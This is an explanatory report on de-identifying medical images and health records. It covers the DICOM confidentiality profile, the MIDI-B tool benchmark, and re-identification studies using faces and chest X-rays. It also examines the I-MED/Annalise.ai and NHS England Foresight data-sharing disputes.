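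The chest X-ray models also benefited from earlier training on 210,652 images from MIMIC-CXR. The privacy guarantee covers the German patients whose X-rays were used in later training, but not the Boston patients in MIMIC-CXR. In a concurrent study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that diagnostic models trained with differential privacy performed about as well as ordinary ones on data from outside sources, even under very strict privacy settings. That makes the method more useful to companies that plan to sell a model to many hospitals.

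The 2024 experiment compared patients by age, sex and other illnesses, but not by ethnicity. A hospital concerned about a small ethnic group would have to repeat the comparison on its own scans, which would require knowing those patients' ethnicity.

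## Removing identity from a medical image: technical standards and re-identification tests

Under American and European law, a hospital's duties depend heavily on whether a scan still identifies the patient. Software removes most of the identifying information, often following DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), the part of the image-file standard that lists what to remove. Researchers have tested how reliably the software does this and whether they could still recognise patients from the images themselves. In several experiments they could, if they had a photograph or another scan of the same person.

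### Where identity sits in a file

The header has separate fields for the patient's name, date of birth and record number, which software can find easily. It also has free-text fields, where staff can type anything. One example from DICOM is an examination described as "CT chest abdomen pelvis - 55F Dr. Smith". Software could delete everything except the words it recognises as body parts, but it might then keep the name of a Dr. Hand.

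Manufacturers add private fields, and often only the manufacturer knows what they contain. Deleting them all is safest, but some hold information that researchers need, such as the factors that convert the brightness of a PET scan into a standard measurement. The standard lists private fields that are thought to be safe to keep, though manufacturers do not guarantee that they are.

Ultrasound machines routinely burn text into the image itself, while CT scanners normally do not. The radiologist's report may also name the patient or a doctor. The standard covers reports stored inside DICOM files, but many reports are ordinary text in another system and need to be de-identified separately.

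The anatomy in an image can also identify someone. A detailed head scan includes the face, and a chest X-ray shows ribs and lungs whose shapes differ from person to person.

Even large institutions have missed identifiers. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays with the US National Institutes of Health in 2017, but cancelled two days before the release after the agency warned that they still contained personal information.

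### The DICOM confidentiality profile

Annex E of the DICOM standard sets out a basic profile and twelve options. The basic profile removes information about the patient, relatives, staff and organisations, along with dates, private fields and the unique numbers (UIDs) that identify each examination and image. A table assigns an action to each of several hundred fields.

| Code | What the software does | Example |
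|---|---|---|
| X | Removes the field | Patient's age |
| Z | Empties the field or inserts a dummy value | Patient's name |
| D | Inserts a dummy value, because the field may not be empty | Name of the person who verified a structured report |
| U | Replaces a UID with a new one, consistently across the files | Examination UID |
| C | Rewrites the content without identifying details | Examination description, if the hospital chooses that option |
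| K | Keeps the content | Patient's sex, if the hospital chooses that option |

The software works through a file roughly as follows:

1. It may copy the original values into an encrypted block inside the file, so that someone with the key can restore them later.
2. It removes or replaces every field that the table lists.
3. It keeps or cleans the fields covered by the hospital's chosen options, which override the basic profile.
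4. It replaces the technical information at the start of the file, which can also reveal identity.
5. It marks the file "Patient Identity Removed: YES" and records the method.

The encrypted block is optional, and DICOM includes a warning that today's encryption may be broken while the archive still exists. A hospital that includes the block and keeps the key holds pseudonymised data in the European sense.

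The "YES" in the last step records that someone followed the procedure, but it does not guarantee that nobody can identify the patient. According to the standard, following the profile cannot replace a full de-identification process. The hospital still has to consider why it is sharing the data, who will receive them, which laws apply and how much harm re-identification could do.

### What the options change

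Three options deal with text burned into the picture, recognisable faces, and graphics laid over the image. Another two let the hospital clean structured reports and descriptive text that it would otherwise delete. The remaining seven retain full dates, modified dates, patient characteristics, scanner identity, institution identity, UIDs, and private fields known to be safe. A hospital can choose only one of the two date options.

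In an invented example of how much the options matter, two hospitals de-identify the same chest X-ray header. Hospital A uses the basic profile alone, while Hospital B adds the options for patient characteristics, modified dates and cleaned descriptions.

| Field | Original | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | Anita Rao | Blank | Blank |
| Patient ID | 4471902 | R-2085 (random) | K-6113 (random) |
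| Date of birth | 2 June 1962 | Blank | Blank |
| Age | 58 | Removed | 58 |
| Sex | Female | Blank | Female |
| Ethnic group | South Asian | Removed | South Asian |
| Examination date | 14 March 2021 | Blank | 5 February 2021 |
| Accession number | CX209914 | Blank | Blank |
| Institution | St Anne's Hospital | Removed | Removed |
| Examination description | Chest front view, 58F, Dr Hill | Removed | Chest front view |
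| Scanner's serial number | 88-1370 | Removed | Removed |
| Examination UID | Original number | New number | New number |
| Private fields | Scanner settings | Removed | Removed |
| Body part | Chest | Chest | Chest |

Both hospitals have followed the standard, but only Hospital B's files let a developer check whether a model works equally well for women and men or for different ethnic groups. STANDING Together recommends this check, but the files that allow it also make it easier to single out a patient.

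Hospital B has moved all of this patient's dates back by the same 37 days, so a developer can still see that two of her X-rays were eight months apart. It should use a different shift for each patient, because otherwise anyone who worked out one patient's shift could restore everyone's dates.

A hospital could use the DICOM profile's options to keep the real dates and the scanner's serial number and still follow the profile, although HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule forbids both. Saying that a dataset "follows the DICOM profile" therefore means little without naming the options used. Recipients can check the file, where the software must record them.

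The software may also limit the hospital's choice. Trice Imaging (2024) states that its Uplink product removes burned-in text and modifies dates by default. It does not support the option to retain patient characteristics, so a hospital relying on it would have to supply age and sex another way.

### Text and faces in the picture

The basic profile does not cover the image itself. To remove burned-in text under the standard, a hospital has to choose the option for doing so. It also has to change the stored image, because the recipient's software might ignore a black box laid on top. The hospital may remove all text, including harmless labels, which is safer than relying on software to detect which words identify someone.

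The option for recognisable faces has a more serious drawback. DICOM acknowledges that removing enough of the image to prevent recognition may make it useless for its purpose, as it might with dental images. The hospital may then need a compromise based on ethical approval and patients' informed consent, which technical standards don't usually refer back to.

According to the DICOM standard, replacing unique identifiers (UIDs) stops a recipient from looking up the original examination by number, but someone with access to the hospital's archive can still find it by comparing the images. Cropping out text or adding noise does not prevent this. The standard describes re-identification as "nearly always possible" for anyone who has the originals, as long as the released image is still usable.

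This kind of matching can benefit patients because it may let a hospital find a patient's X-ray in the released dataset even after deleting the code, and withdraw the image, at least from future copies.

### MIDI-B: testing the tools

Few outsiders can test de-identification software because they would need real patients' identifiers. The Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark (MIDI-B), which the US National Cancer Institute ran with two partners in 2024, used invented ones instead. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers took real scans from a public cancer archive, which had already removed the patients' details, and inserted false names, dates and numbers. They also prepared an answer key listing what a tool should remove, change or keep.

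The final test had 29,660 images from 322 patients, in 428 series (sets of related images from one examination). It included X-rays, mammograms, ultrasound images and CT, MRI and PET scans. Eighty people registered and ten teams finished. Each team could submit only once.

The answer key contained 581,265 required actions of ten kinds. The rules combined HIPAA's Safe Harbor list, the DICOM profile and the cancer archive's own practices. Tools had to shift dates, which preserves more information than keeping only the year. The organisers treated this as compatible with Safe Harbor. Teams' scores, the percentage of actions they performed correctly, ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%.

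Most of the actions behind these high scores involved keeping harmless information. Only 5,816 involved removing identifying text from the header, and 15 involved removing text burned into the picture. The winning team handled 11 of those 15 incorrectly.

| | Team 2 (winner) | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Official score | 99.93% | 99.91% |
| Errors in 5,816 removals of header text | 142 | 103 |
| Errors in 15 removals of burned-in text | 11 | 0 |
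| Score if all ten kinds of action count equally | 92.39% | 99.79% |

The winner would have come eighth if each kind of action had counted equally. Another team scored 99.68% overall but made errors in 1,338 (23%) of the header text removals. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring gave too little weight to burned-in text, and that 15 examples are too few to compare the tools on it. A hospital choosing software should therefore ask how many identifiers each tool missed, because the overall score could reflect almost none of those misses.

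Many errors involved free text. In the examination description "BREAST^ROUTINE for MASS for 311-25-3722", the software deleted "MASS", which is the reason for the scan, but left the number, which looks like an American Social Security number. In the pictures, some tools removed only half of a patient's name or left the date of birth. One blacked out "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which describes the patient's position, and another damaged the image of the anatomy.

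Most teams searched for identifiers with fixed text patterns and keywords. Two also used large language models trained on medical text, an approach Pei and colleagues consider promising. Many teams had to adjust their patterns to fit the practice data, even patterns they had refined for years at their own hospitals. A tool that works well at one hospital may therefore do worse at another, particularly one that uses a language other than English, since all the test data were in English.

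Some of the recorded errors may not have been real failures. Michie and Doran (2025), in *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem*, improved their score to 99.61% after the competition. They estimated that genuine failures affected only 0.19% of actions, which would make roughly half of their remaining errors disagreements about the rules. They were still discussing parts of the answer key with the organisers.

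The best result on header text still left 103 errors, about one for every four series. The organisers had planted identifiers, so an ordinary archive would probably produce fewer errors. Human reviewers can catch some of the rest, but if the software shows them only the text it flags, they will not see a name it missed. Stanford has several people look at every image, which is slow but does not depend on software detecting the identifiers.

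### Matching head scans to photographs

Removing every name from a scan does not protect a participant's identity if someone can recognise the face. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, tested this with 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had recently had a head MRI. They photographed each volunteer, rebuilt a face from each scan, and used commercial face-recognition software to compare the faces with the photographs.

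The software ranked the correct scan first for 70 of the 84 people (83%) and among the top five for 80 (95%). Guessing would have been right about once in 84 attempts. In an earlier study, software from 2008 matched only 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans.

The experiment's main weakness is that everyone's scan was in the set. *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts*, a later study of face removal, raises this objection but still calls the accuracy worrying. Someone searching a real research database for a neighbour would not know whether the neighbour had taken part, and the software could return a convincing match to a stranger.

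Schwarz and colleagues started with a photograph of a known person and looked for that person among a few dozen scans. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* explains that this is much easier than starting with an unknown person's scan and searching the whole world for a name. The easier search is still a realistic danger, because an employer or former partner would already know whose diagnosis they wanted to find.

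Later tests have produced higher match rates. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans*, a 2026 study of adults with Down syndrome, cites earlier reports that matched scans to photographs with an accuracy of up to 98% for MRI, 78% to 83% for CT and 42% for PET. Microsoft has since restricted access to the face-recognition service used to reach the 98% figure.

Free software can also re-identify people, though less well. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) tried several free programs on photographs and MRI scans of 182 people. The best matched 58% to 59% of them correctly, while some older image-matching methods matched nobody. One company's restrictions therefore reduce the risk but do not remove it.

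There is less good evidence about searches of very large collections. PHUSE's *Why the Pharma Industry Needs the Imaging Data Anonymization Guideline*, an article from an industry forum on clinical research data, gives a rate approaching 50% for scans matched against hundreds of millions of public images. If correct, this figure would largely answer the objection that the experiments were too small. But the article names no study, so readers cannot check the method behind it.

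### Removing the face

Face-removal software either strips away everything except the brain or changes only the face. Some large collections of brain scans, such as OpenNeuro, require this step before they accept a scan. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) states that any DICOM data for public release or research sharing must have facial features obscured to comply with HIPAA and the GDPR. The law is less clear, and specialists at the National Cancer Institute's 2023 workshop were still discussing whether a brain scan counts as a "comparable image" under HIPAA's Safe Harbor list.

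A face removed from a medical image can sometimes be recovered. *Refacing* (Abramian and Eklund, 2018) used a generative model, which creates new images, to restore facial features to anonymised MRI scans. A restored face may be partly invented, but the experiment showed that an image that looks anonymous can still contain clues to the missing face.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, compared four defacing tools on scans of 88 patients with brain tumours and 97 with head and neck cancer. They measured how well face-recognition software could tell a patient's own altered scan from other patients' scans. An AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.5 means that the software did no better than chance.

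| Tool | Method | AUC across scan types | Effect on the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshear | Cuts off the whole face | 0.61–0.74 | Changed the volume of several structures by 10% to 87% |
| Carina's deidentifier | Blurs the face | 0.59–0.80 | Preserved volumes, but changed CT brightness in the eyes by 24.5% |
| mri_reface | Substitutes an average face | 0.70–0.91 | Changed the volume of the eyes by 5% and the lenses by 9% |
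| biometric_mask | Removes part of the face | 0.76–0.94 | Changed the volume of the jaw by 39% and the mouth cavity by 69% |

Quickshear protected privacy best overall but damaged the scans badly. The damage may not matter to someone studying the brain, but a researcher planning radiotherapy for mouth cancer needs the mouth to be intact in the scan. Wang and colleagues preferred Carina's tool and mri_reface as compromises, and noted that the best choice depends on the purpose.

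The researchers had no photographs of the patients, so their privacy figures come from comparing each altered scan with its original. This is probably easier than matching a photograph, so the figures may overstate the risk from a stranger who has only a picture from social media. But the researchers also excluded scans on which a tool had visibly failed, and a hospital that did not check its results might release such scans with the face intact.

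Checking defaced scans takes time. For *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline* (2025), a biomedical engineer inspected all 2,566 scans to confirm that the eyes, nose and mouth had been removed and the brain was intact.

Tools also need testing on different groups of people. A program that substitutes an average face could work less well for patients whose faces differ greatly from it. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* describes such a test by the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large American study. The initiative's committee reviewed eleven methods and tested four on 183 scans of 61 racially and ethnically diverse participants. It chose mri_reface, mainly because it had not altered the brain in any of the images.

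### Matching one chest X-ray to another

A chest X-ray does not show the patient's face, but it is almost as distinctive. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a model on the National Institutes of Health's public chest X-rays to decide whether two images showed the same person. They tested it on 100,000 pairs of X-rays from patients who were not in the training data. Half of the pairs showed the same patient twice, and half showed two different patients.

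The model was right for 95.55% of the pairs, with an AUC of 0.994. It missed 3,566 of the 50,000 matching pairs and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 non-matching pairs. New disease barely affected the results. A version of the model still recognised 86% of matching pairs when the X-rays were twelve years apart. Its decisions depended mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs.

An error rate of 889 in 50,000 is low for a single comparison, but a search that compared one X-ray with 100,000 images of other people would produce about 1,800 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works much better. In a separate test on the same collection, the most similar image belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time. On outside collections such as CheXpert, the figure was up to 94.4%. However, if the collection contains no other X-ray of the patient, the top result will be wrong.

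Chest X-rays have no obvious equivalent of face removal. Brain researchers can usually work with scans that leave out the face, but a model that detects collapsed lungs needs images of the lungs. Blurring the features that identify the patient would often blur the disease as well.

Hospitals could also use this technology to catch X-rays that staff have filed under the wrong patient, as Ueda and Morishita (2023) propose in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*. Better matching could prevent a wrong diagnosis, but it could also make the hospital's public data less anonymous.

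### From a matching scan to a name

Matching two X-rays shows that they come from the same person, but it does not identify that person unless one of the X-rays already has a name attached. Photographs with names are common on the internet, while named X-rays are mostly held by hospitals, clinics, insurers and patients. A stranger is therefore less likely to identify someone from a chest X-ray than from a head scan, even though the model that matched X-rays was very accurate.

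The risk is higher when the recipient already holds medical records. If an insurer matched a named X-ray from a claim to the same patient in a public dataset, it could read the diagnoses attached to the patient's other X-rays, including some that the patient never disclosed to the insurer. The New Zealand dataset had this weakness.

Linking datasets can also harm patients before anyone learns their names. If one dataset gives a patient's age and ethnic group and another gives the hospital and year, matching the patient's X-rays across the two combines all four details. Each dataset's custodian may have judged its details too vague to identify anyone, without considering that the X-rays could link the two datasets.

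Under the GDPR, a hospital chain that owns clinics across the country would find it much harder than a small start-up to argue that coded X-rays are anonymous in its hands. Publishing the X-rays for anyone to download is the riskiest choice because the custodian cannot know what data the recipients already have. Controlled access and a contract that forbids matching do more to protect chest X-rays than cleaning the header again.

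### Models that reproduce their training images

A company can also reveal a scan without sharing the file, because some generative models memorise training images and later produce near copies. PHUSE reports that diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, have memorised over a third of their training samples and reproduced more than two-thirds in near-identical form. It does not name the research or say what the two-thirds is a share of. The figures suggest the problem can be serious, but do not show how common it is among medical models.

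If a model produced a near copy of a patient's chest X-ray, someone with a named X-ray of that patient might be able to match the two. Any name left in the training image could also appear in the copy. The patient's risk would then depend on how carefully the hospital had removed identifying details from the files, even if the files had never left a secure system.

Before release, developers of generative models could check generated images for near copies of training images, using the kind of matching that Packhäuser and colleagues tested. The results would also help show whether a model meets the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity. Training with differential privacy sets a more formal limit on memorization but somewhat reduces accuracy.

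### The PHUSE guideline

In early 2026, PHUSE was inviting comments on a draft Imaging Data Anonymization Guideline, written mainly for drug companies that share scans from clinical trials. Imaging experts, data scientists, regulators and technology companies had worked on the draft. PHUSE argues that inconsistent anonymisation makes companies and hospitals reluctant to share images or join projects that train a model at several sites.

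The draft covers header fields, including dates, UIDs, free text and private fields, and calls for consistent treatment across scan types. For the image itself, it sets requirements for finding and removing burned-in text and choosing validated face-removal methods. It also covers file names, folder structures and quality checks, which the DICOM profile largely leaves to the hospital.

The PHUSE guideline would mainly contribute a common minimum for de-identification. Two companies can now follow the DICOM profile and still remove different information from their scans. If both adopted the guideline, a researcher combining their data would know better what each had removed. PHUSE also plans technical instructions and worked examples, which smaller institutions may need more than another list of principles.

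The guideline would be voluntary, and PHUSE describes it as aligned with HIPAA, the GDPR and the DICOM profiles. Aligning with both laws is difficult because the GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers. A company could follow the guideline fully and still have to assess each recipient before calling its scans anonymous in Europe.

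## Two disputes over data used without consent: I-MED in Australia and Foresight in England

After a radiology company in Australia gave millions of scans to an AI developer, the case was decided entirely by whether the data still identified anyone. That question settled much less in England. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, paused a model trained on de-identified records because doctors objected that GPs (family doctors) had supplied part of the data only for Covid-19 research.

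### What I-MED gave Annalise.ai

I-MED Radiology Network is Australia's largest imaging company, with 250 clinics that carry out over six million procedures a year. It set up Annalise.ai as a joint venture with Harrison.ai, a healthcare AI company, to build software that helps radiologists read scans. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies, including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds, and a similar number of written reports. A study is one complete imaging session and may include several images. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent.

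These figures come from findings that Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published in July 2025. The OAIC gives only an upper limit for the number of studies, but even a tenth of that limit would be about 13 times the number of examinations in MIMIC-CXR.

The OAIC learned of the sharing from news reports on 19 September 2024 and began preliminary inquiries the next day. Its main concern was Australian Privacy Principle 6, which lets an organisation use or disclose personal information for the purpose it was collected for, but requires consent or an exception for any other purpose. For sensitive information, which includes health information, the new purpose must also be directly related to the original one.

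I-MED argued that the scans were no longer personal information, so the privacy principles did not apply to the sharing. If that was right, the OAIC did not have to decide whether training a commercial model is directly related to diagnosing a patient. The OAIC therefore focused its inquiry on how I-MED had de-identified the data.

### Six processing steps and a contract

I-MED processed the data in six steps before sharing them:

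1. It separated the patient data from the underlying dataset.
2. It scanned the records with text recognition software.
3. It used two hashing techniques, which replace a value with a scrambled string, on details such as patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers.
4. It moved dates to a random date within a set number of years.
5. It merged certain fields into large groups so that unusual patients did not stand out.
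6. It redacted any text inside an image or within 10% of its boundary.

The contract prohibited Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make the data "reasonably identifiable" and from disclosing or publishing them. Annalise.ai had to store the data in a secure environment and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. These terms resemble the duties the Stanford framework would place on anyone who receives scans.

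Annalise.ai received some personal information because de-identification had failed in what OAIC calls a very small number of cases. It found and reported these cases, and the material was then deleted or de-identified. OAIC does not say how many cases there were or which identifiers remained, so readers cannot tell whether they were initials or full names and addresses. In a collection of nearly 30 million studies, one failure per million would affect about 30 studies. The reported cases also include only the failures that Annalise.ai noticed.

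### The "reasonably identifiable" test

Under Australia's Privacy Act, information is personal if it is about an identified person or one who is "reasonably identifiable". The test is objective and depends on the context in which an organisation holds, uses or discloses the information. Relevant factors include how costly, difficult, practical and likely re-identification would be. Information will generally not count as personal if identifying someone is technically possible but so impractical that there is almost no likelihood of it happening.

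The Australian approach is closer to the GDPR's test, which considers the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, than to HIPAA's Safe Harbor list. If the hashed patient numbers stayed in the files, the files would probably have failed Safe Harbor, which does not accept codes derived from a patient's details. In Australia the hashed numbers were one factor among several, and the contract and the secure environment also counted in I-MED's favour.

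OAIC staff examined samples of the scans and other data and found no identifiable personal information. They also found that I-MED's methods included many practices endorsed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as keeping the two companies' computer environments separate. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, accepted that some risk of re-identification remained but considered it low enough. She regarded the known errors as relatively minor and properly handled, and closed the inquiries without further action.

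In its shorter announcement, OAIC stresses that it never opened a formal investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents. It adds that the case study is not an endorsement of I-MED's practices or an assurance that the company complies with the privacy principles more broadly. The commissioner could still investigate. But OAIC calls the case a "beneficial example of good privacy practices", and other companies will probably notice that phrase more than the disclaimer.

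### Whether the outcome was right

Patients have some reason to feel that the inquiry missed their complaint. Someone who has a sore knee X-rayed at a clinic probably does not expect the clinic's owner to use the image to help build a commercial product through a joint venture. I-MED had announced that Annalise.ai would train on millions of anonymised images, but few patients read media releases. I-MED could have put a poster in each waiting room at little cost. Even under the Stanford framework, which allows sharing without consent, patients should be able to learn how their data may be used.

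Once the commissioner accepted that the data were not personal, the lack of notice was no longer relevant under the Privacy Act. But I-MED had started with identifiable scans and had to process them to de-identify them. In its published reasons, the OAIC did not discuss whether I-MED should have told patients about that step. In the EU, I-MED would have needed a legal basis for it, and after *EDPS v SRB* it would probably have had to tell patients what kind of company was receiving the scans.

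Another objection is that the six steps dealt with text, numbers and dates but not anatomy, which can identify someone in a chest X-ray or head scan. The OAIC does not mention face removal. Annalise.ai would still have needed a named scan or photograph to identify anyone, and its contract forbade it to make the data identifiable. The risk was probably low while Annalise.ai kept the data secure, but would have risen if someone had stolen them.

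The evidence was also fairly weak, because I-MED and Annalise.ai supplied the samples themselves, and clean samples cannot rule out rare failures among millions of studies.

Even so, the commissioner's decision seems right under the test she had to apply. If any theoretical chance of re-identification made data personal, hardly any useful scans would qualify as de-identified, and companies would have less reason to remove identifiers. I-MED did more than delete names, and Annalise.ai reported the mistakes it found. Asking for consent afterwards would have meant contacting a very large number of former patients, with the usual risk of a less representative dataset.

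The weakest part of the outcome is the lack of notice. Australia could keep its identifiability test and still require imaging companies to publish the names of AI developers that receive their patients' scans, so that patients don't have to learn about such projects from the news. The transfers to Annalise.ai ended more than two years before OAIC published its October 2024 guidance on developing and training generative AI models. In her foreword to the I-MED findings, Kind says developers should start with privacy by design, which may include a privacy impact assessment and removing personal information from training data. She does not say they should notify patients whose data have been de-identified.

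The inquiry did not consider fairness because fairness does not affect whether data are personal. One of the privacy measures, merging unusual patients into large groups, may have made fairness harder to check. Safe Harbor's single category for everyone aged 90 or over has the same effect.

### Foresight and what NHS England approved

Foresight is a generative model that treats a patient's medical history as a series of events and predicts the next one, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including diagnoses, hospital admissions and medications. The data did not include scans, though the team hoped to add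 imaging later.

The training took place in NHS England's secure processing environment, where the model and the data stayed. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, announced the project on 7 May 2025 and said the model could predict events such as heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses, so that doctors could act earlier.

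Some of the data came from GPs. Early in the pandemic, so many organisations wanted GP records that practices struggled to handle the requests. On 15 April 2020 the British Medical Association (BMA), which represents doctors, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) agreed through their Joint GP IT Committee to support a single national collection as a "tactical solution" for the emergency. NHS England (2026) tells patients in a notice that the health secretary directed it to collect the data for Covid-19 purposes and that practices are legally required to provide them. It also promises to consult the BMA and the RCGP on all requests for access. Two advisory groups should consider any request for records of individual patients, even if a code has replaced their names.

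NHS England had approved a research programme much broader than Foresight. The programme, named as COVID-IMPACT-UK in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a June 2025 meeting, studied how Covid-19 and other health conditions affect each other. The applicant was the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), and sixteen universities were the data controllers, which decide how and why to use personal data. A group representing GPs had discussed the application in June 2020 and July 2021, and NHS England's other advisers had discussed it repeatedly between May 2020 and February 2024.

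An internal board at HDR UK approved or rejected individual projects within the programme, under a written procedure quoted in medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group for medical privacy. According to medConfidential, Foresight began only in 2023, and the minutes of the two advisory groups contain no sign that either reviewed it before the announcement. NHS England refers to "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public, but does not mention a review by either group. It appears that NHS England approved a programme of Covid-19 research, and HDR UK's board then approved Foresight as part of it.

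### What the doctors objected to

David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse, a publication for health professionals, that the association had not known anyone was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research to train Foresight, so it was unclear to the BMA whether the correct processes had been followed. In a statement published on 4 June 2025, RCGP chair Kamila Hawthorne said she wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The joint committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

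NHS England agreed to the pause. In minutes dated 5 June, it also recorded that its data protection office was reviewing how the data had been shared. It welcomed the committee's feedback and promised to make such projects more visible. It had already told the research team that no new projects could start under the agreement.

Whether Foresight counts as Covid-19 research depends on how broadly that purpose is defined. The case study describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic" and lists uses beyond Covid-19 as future ones. Heart attacks and diagnoses delayed by clinic closures can both be indirect results of Covid-19. But the model was trained on every kind of medical event in the data, and the May announcement presented it as a general tool for prevention.

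The decisions NHS England's advisers made on eight other proposed projects give some idea of how they might have judged Foresight. On 12 June 2025 they considered whether each project was really about Covid-19. The minutes show that they supported four and opposed four, but medConfidential reports that they rejected most of them. The advisers supported a study of stroke and dementia that included prediction models, although they wanted it to focus on Covid-19. Most of them opposed a study of aortic disease because it had added Covid-19 to a wider project. Foresight resembles the aortic study more than the stroke study, but a narrower version that predicted only the effects of Covid-19 might well have won their support.

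The advisers also asked whether any of the eight projects would use AI, and they wanted the data controllers to know what would happen to the results of any models after the projects ended. It would have been useful to raise both points about Foresight before it was trained.

### Whether the records were anonymous

NHS England also argued that data protection law did not apply. DESIblitz, a news site, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the data were anonymised and that the GDPR "would therefore not apply". Legal experts objected that de-identified data are not necessarily anonymous.

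The critics are probably right, at least about NHS England itself. It collects patients' names, addresses and NHS numbers from GPs. medConfidential says NHS England replaced these details with a pseudonym and left the rest of each record untouched, and ICO guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal. The group gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The dates of the births stay in her record, so anyone who recognises them could read everything else linked to her pseudonym.

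This seems plausible from the numbers. Between November 2018 and December 2023 there are about 400 million possible sets of three dates at least nine months apart, far more than the number of women in England, so few mothers would share all three dates with someone else. Only approved researchers could see the records, which made misuse much less likely but did not by itself make the records anonymous.

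medConfidential raises a similar concern about the trained model. It says that the project had not assessed how to prove that a file of several gigabytes contained no personal data. Keeping the model in the secure environment limits the risk, but the team would need an answer before NHS England could let the model out for use in hospitals.

### Confidentiality and the right to opt out

English doctors also have a duty of confidentiality under common law, which judges have developed through their decisions. They may not disclose what a patient tells them in confidence without a proper reason, such as the patient's consent or a legal requirement. Official guidance, *NHS England’s protection of patient data*, lists this duty separately from the UK's version of the GDPR, so an organisation has to satisfy both. Norwegian researchers similarly have to deal with both confidentiality and data protection.

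The GPs did not breach this duty by sending patients' data to NHS England, because the law required them to. Under NHS England's rules, researchers who later apply for access need their own legal basis under confidentiality law only if they want identifiable data. If the data given to the Foresight team counted as de-identified, the team did not need patients' consent under those rules. But some patients may tell their GP less if they hear that their records went to a project the GP knew nothing about.

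Patients in England have two main ways to refuse data sharing. A Type 1 objection, registered with their GP practice, stops the practice from sharing identifiable information for purposes other than their care, unless the law requires it. The law did require it for the Covid-19 collection, but NHS England agreed to respect these objections, so the collection excluded the GP records of patients who had registered one.

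The national data opt-out is a wider choice about the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. It did not stop GPs from sending data to NHS England, because the law required them to send it. NHS England decides case by case whether to apply the opt-out when sharing the data with others, but generally does not apply it for work on Covid-19. A patient who had used only the national opt-out could therefore still be in Foresight's training data.

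If Foresight was not really Covid-19 research, the pandemic exception should not have overridden the national opt-out. But NHS England had a second reason for not applying the opt-out: the data were de-identified. By that reasoning, the opt-out would not have applied even if everyone had agreed that the project went beyond Covid-19. This might reasonably surprise patients who thought they had refused research.

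### What has happened since the pause

Little of the review has taken place in public. NHS England's advisers received an update in August 2025, but the minutes list it under a confidential session. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of information requests.

medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* gives an account of how the ICO's inquiry ended. HDR UK told the regulator that it had made no decisions about access. The ICO then found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, so the basis of the complaint against HDR UK fell away. medConfidential also writes that the ICO accepted that the project was for Covid-19 research but found that NHS England's rules had not been followed. The group is openly hostile to HDR UK, and in medConfidential's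 *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) it says that the investigation report does not seem to be public. Readers should therefore treat its account with some caution.

If the account is correct, it was unclear who was accountable for the data. NHS England's minutes name sixteen universities as data controllers, while the regulator apparently held NHS England responsible. The organisation whose board chose the projects was not a controller according to either the minutes or the regulator. A patient in May 2025 would have had trouble finding out where to complain.

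In August 2026, researchers from the project published a preprint about the model. Passages quoted by medConfidential show that they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, and had tested predictions of direct and indirect Covid-19 outcomes. When NHS England paused their access, they had not yet asked to take even summary results out of the secure environment, so it is hard for anyone else to judge how well Foresight works. medConfidential reasonably asks what evidence supported the optimistic claims at the launch.

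The same problem affects the fairness argument for Foresight, which is otherwise good. NHS England points out that whole-population data include minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often miss. But medConfidential notes that the preprint's list of datasets omits a special collection that NHS England compiled to improve its ethnicity records. A dataset can include almost everyone and still have poor information about each person's group. Without published results for each group, the size of the dataset does not show that the model is fair.

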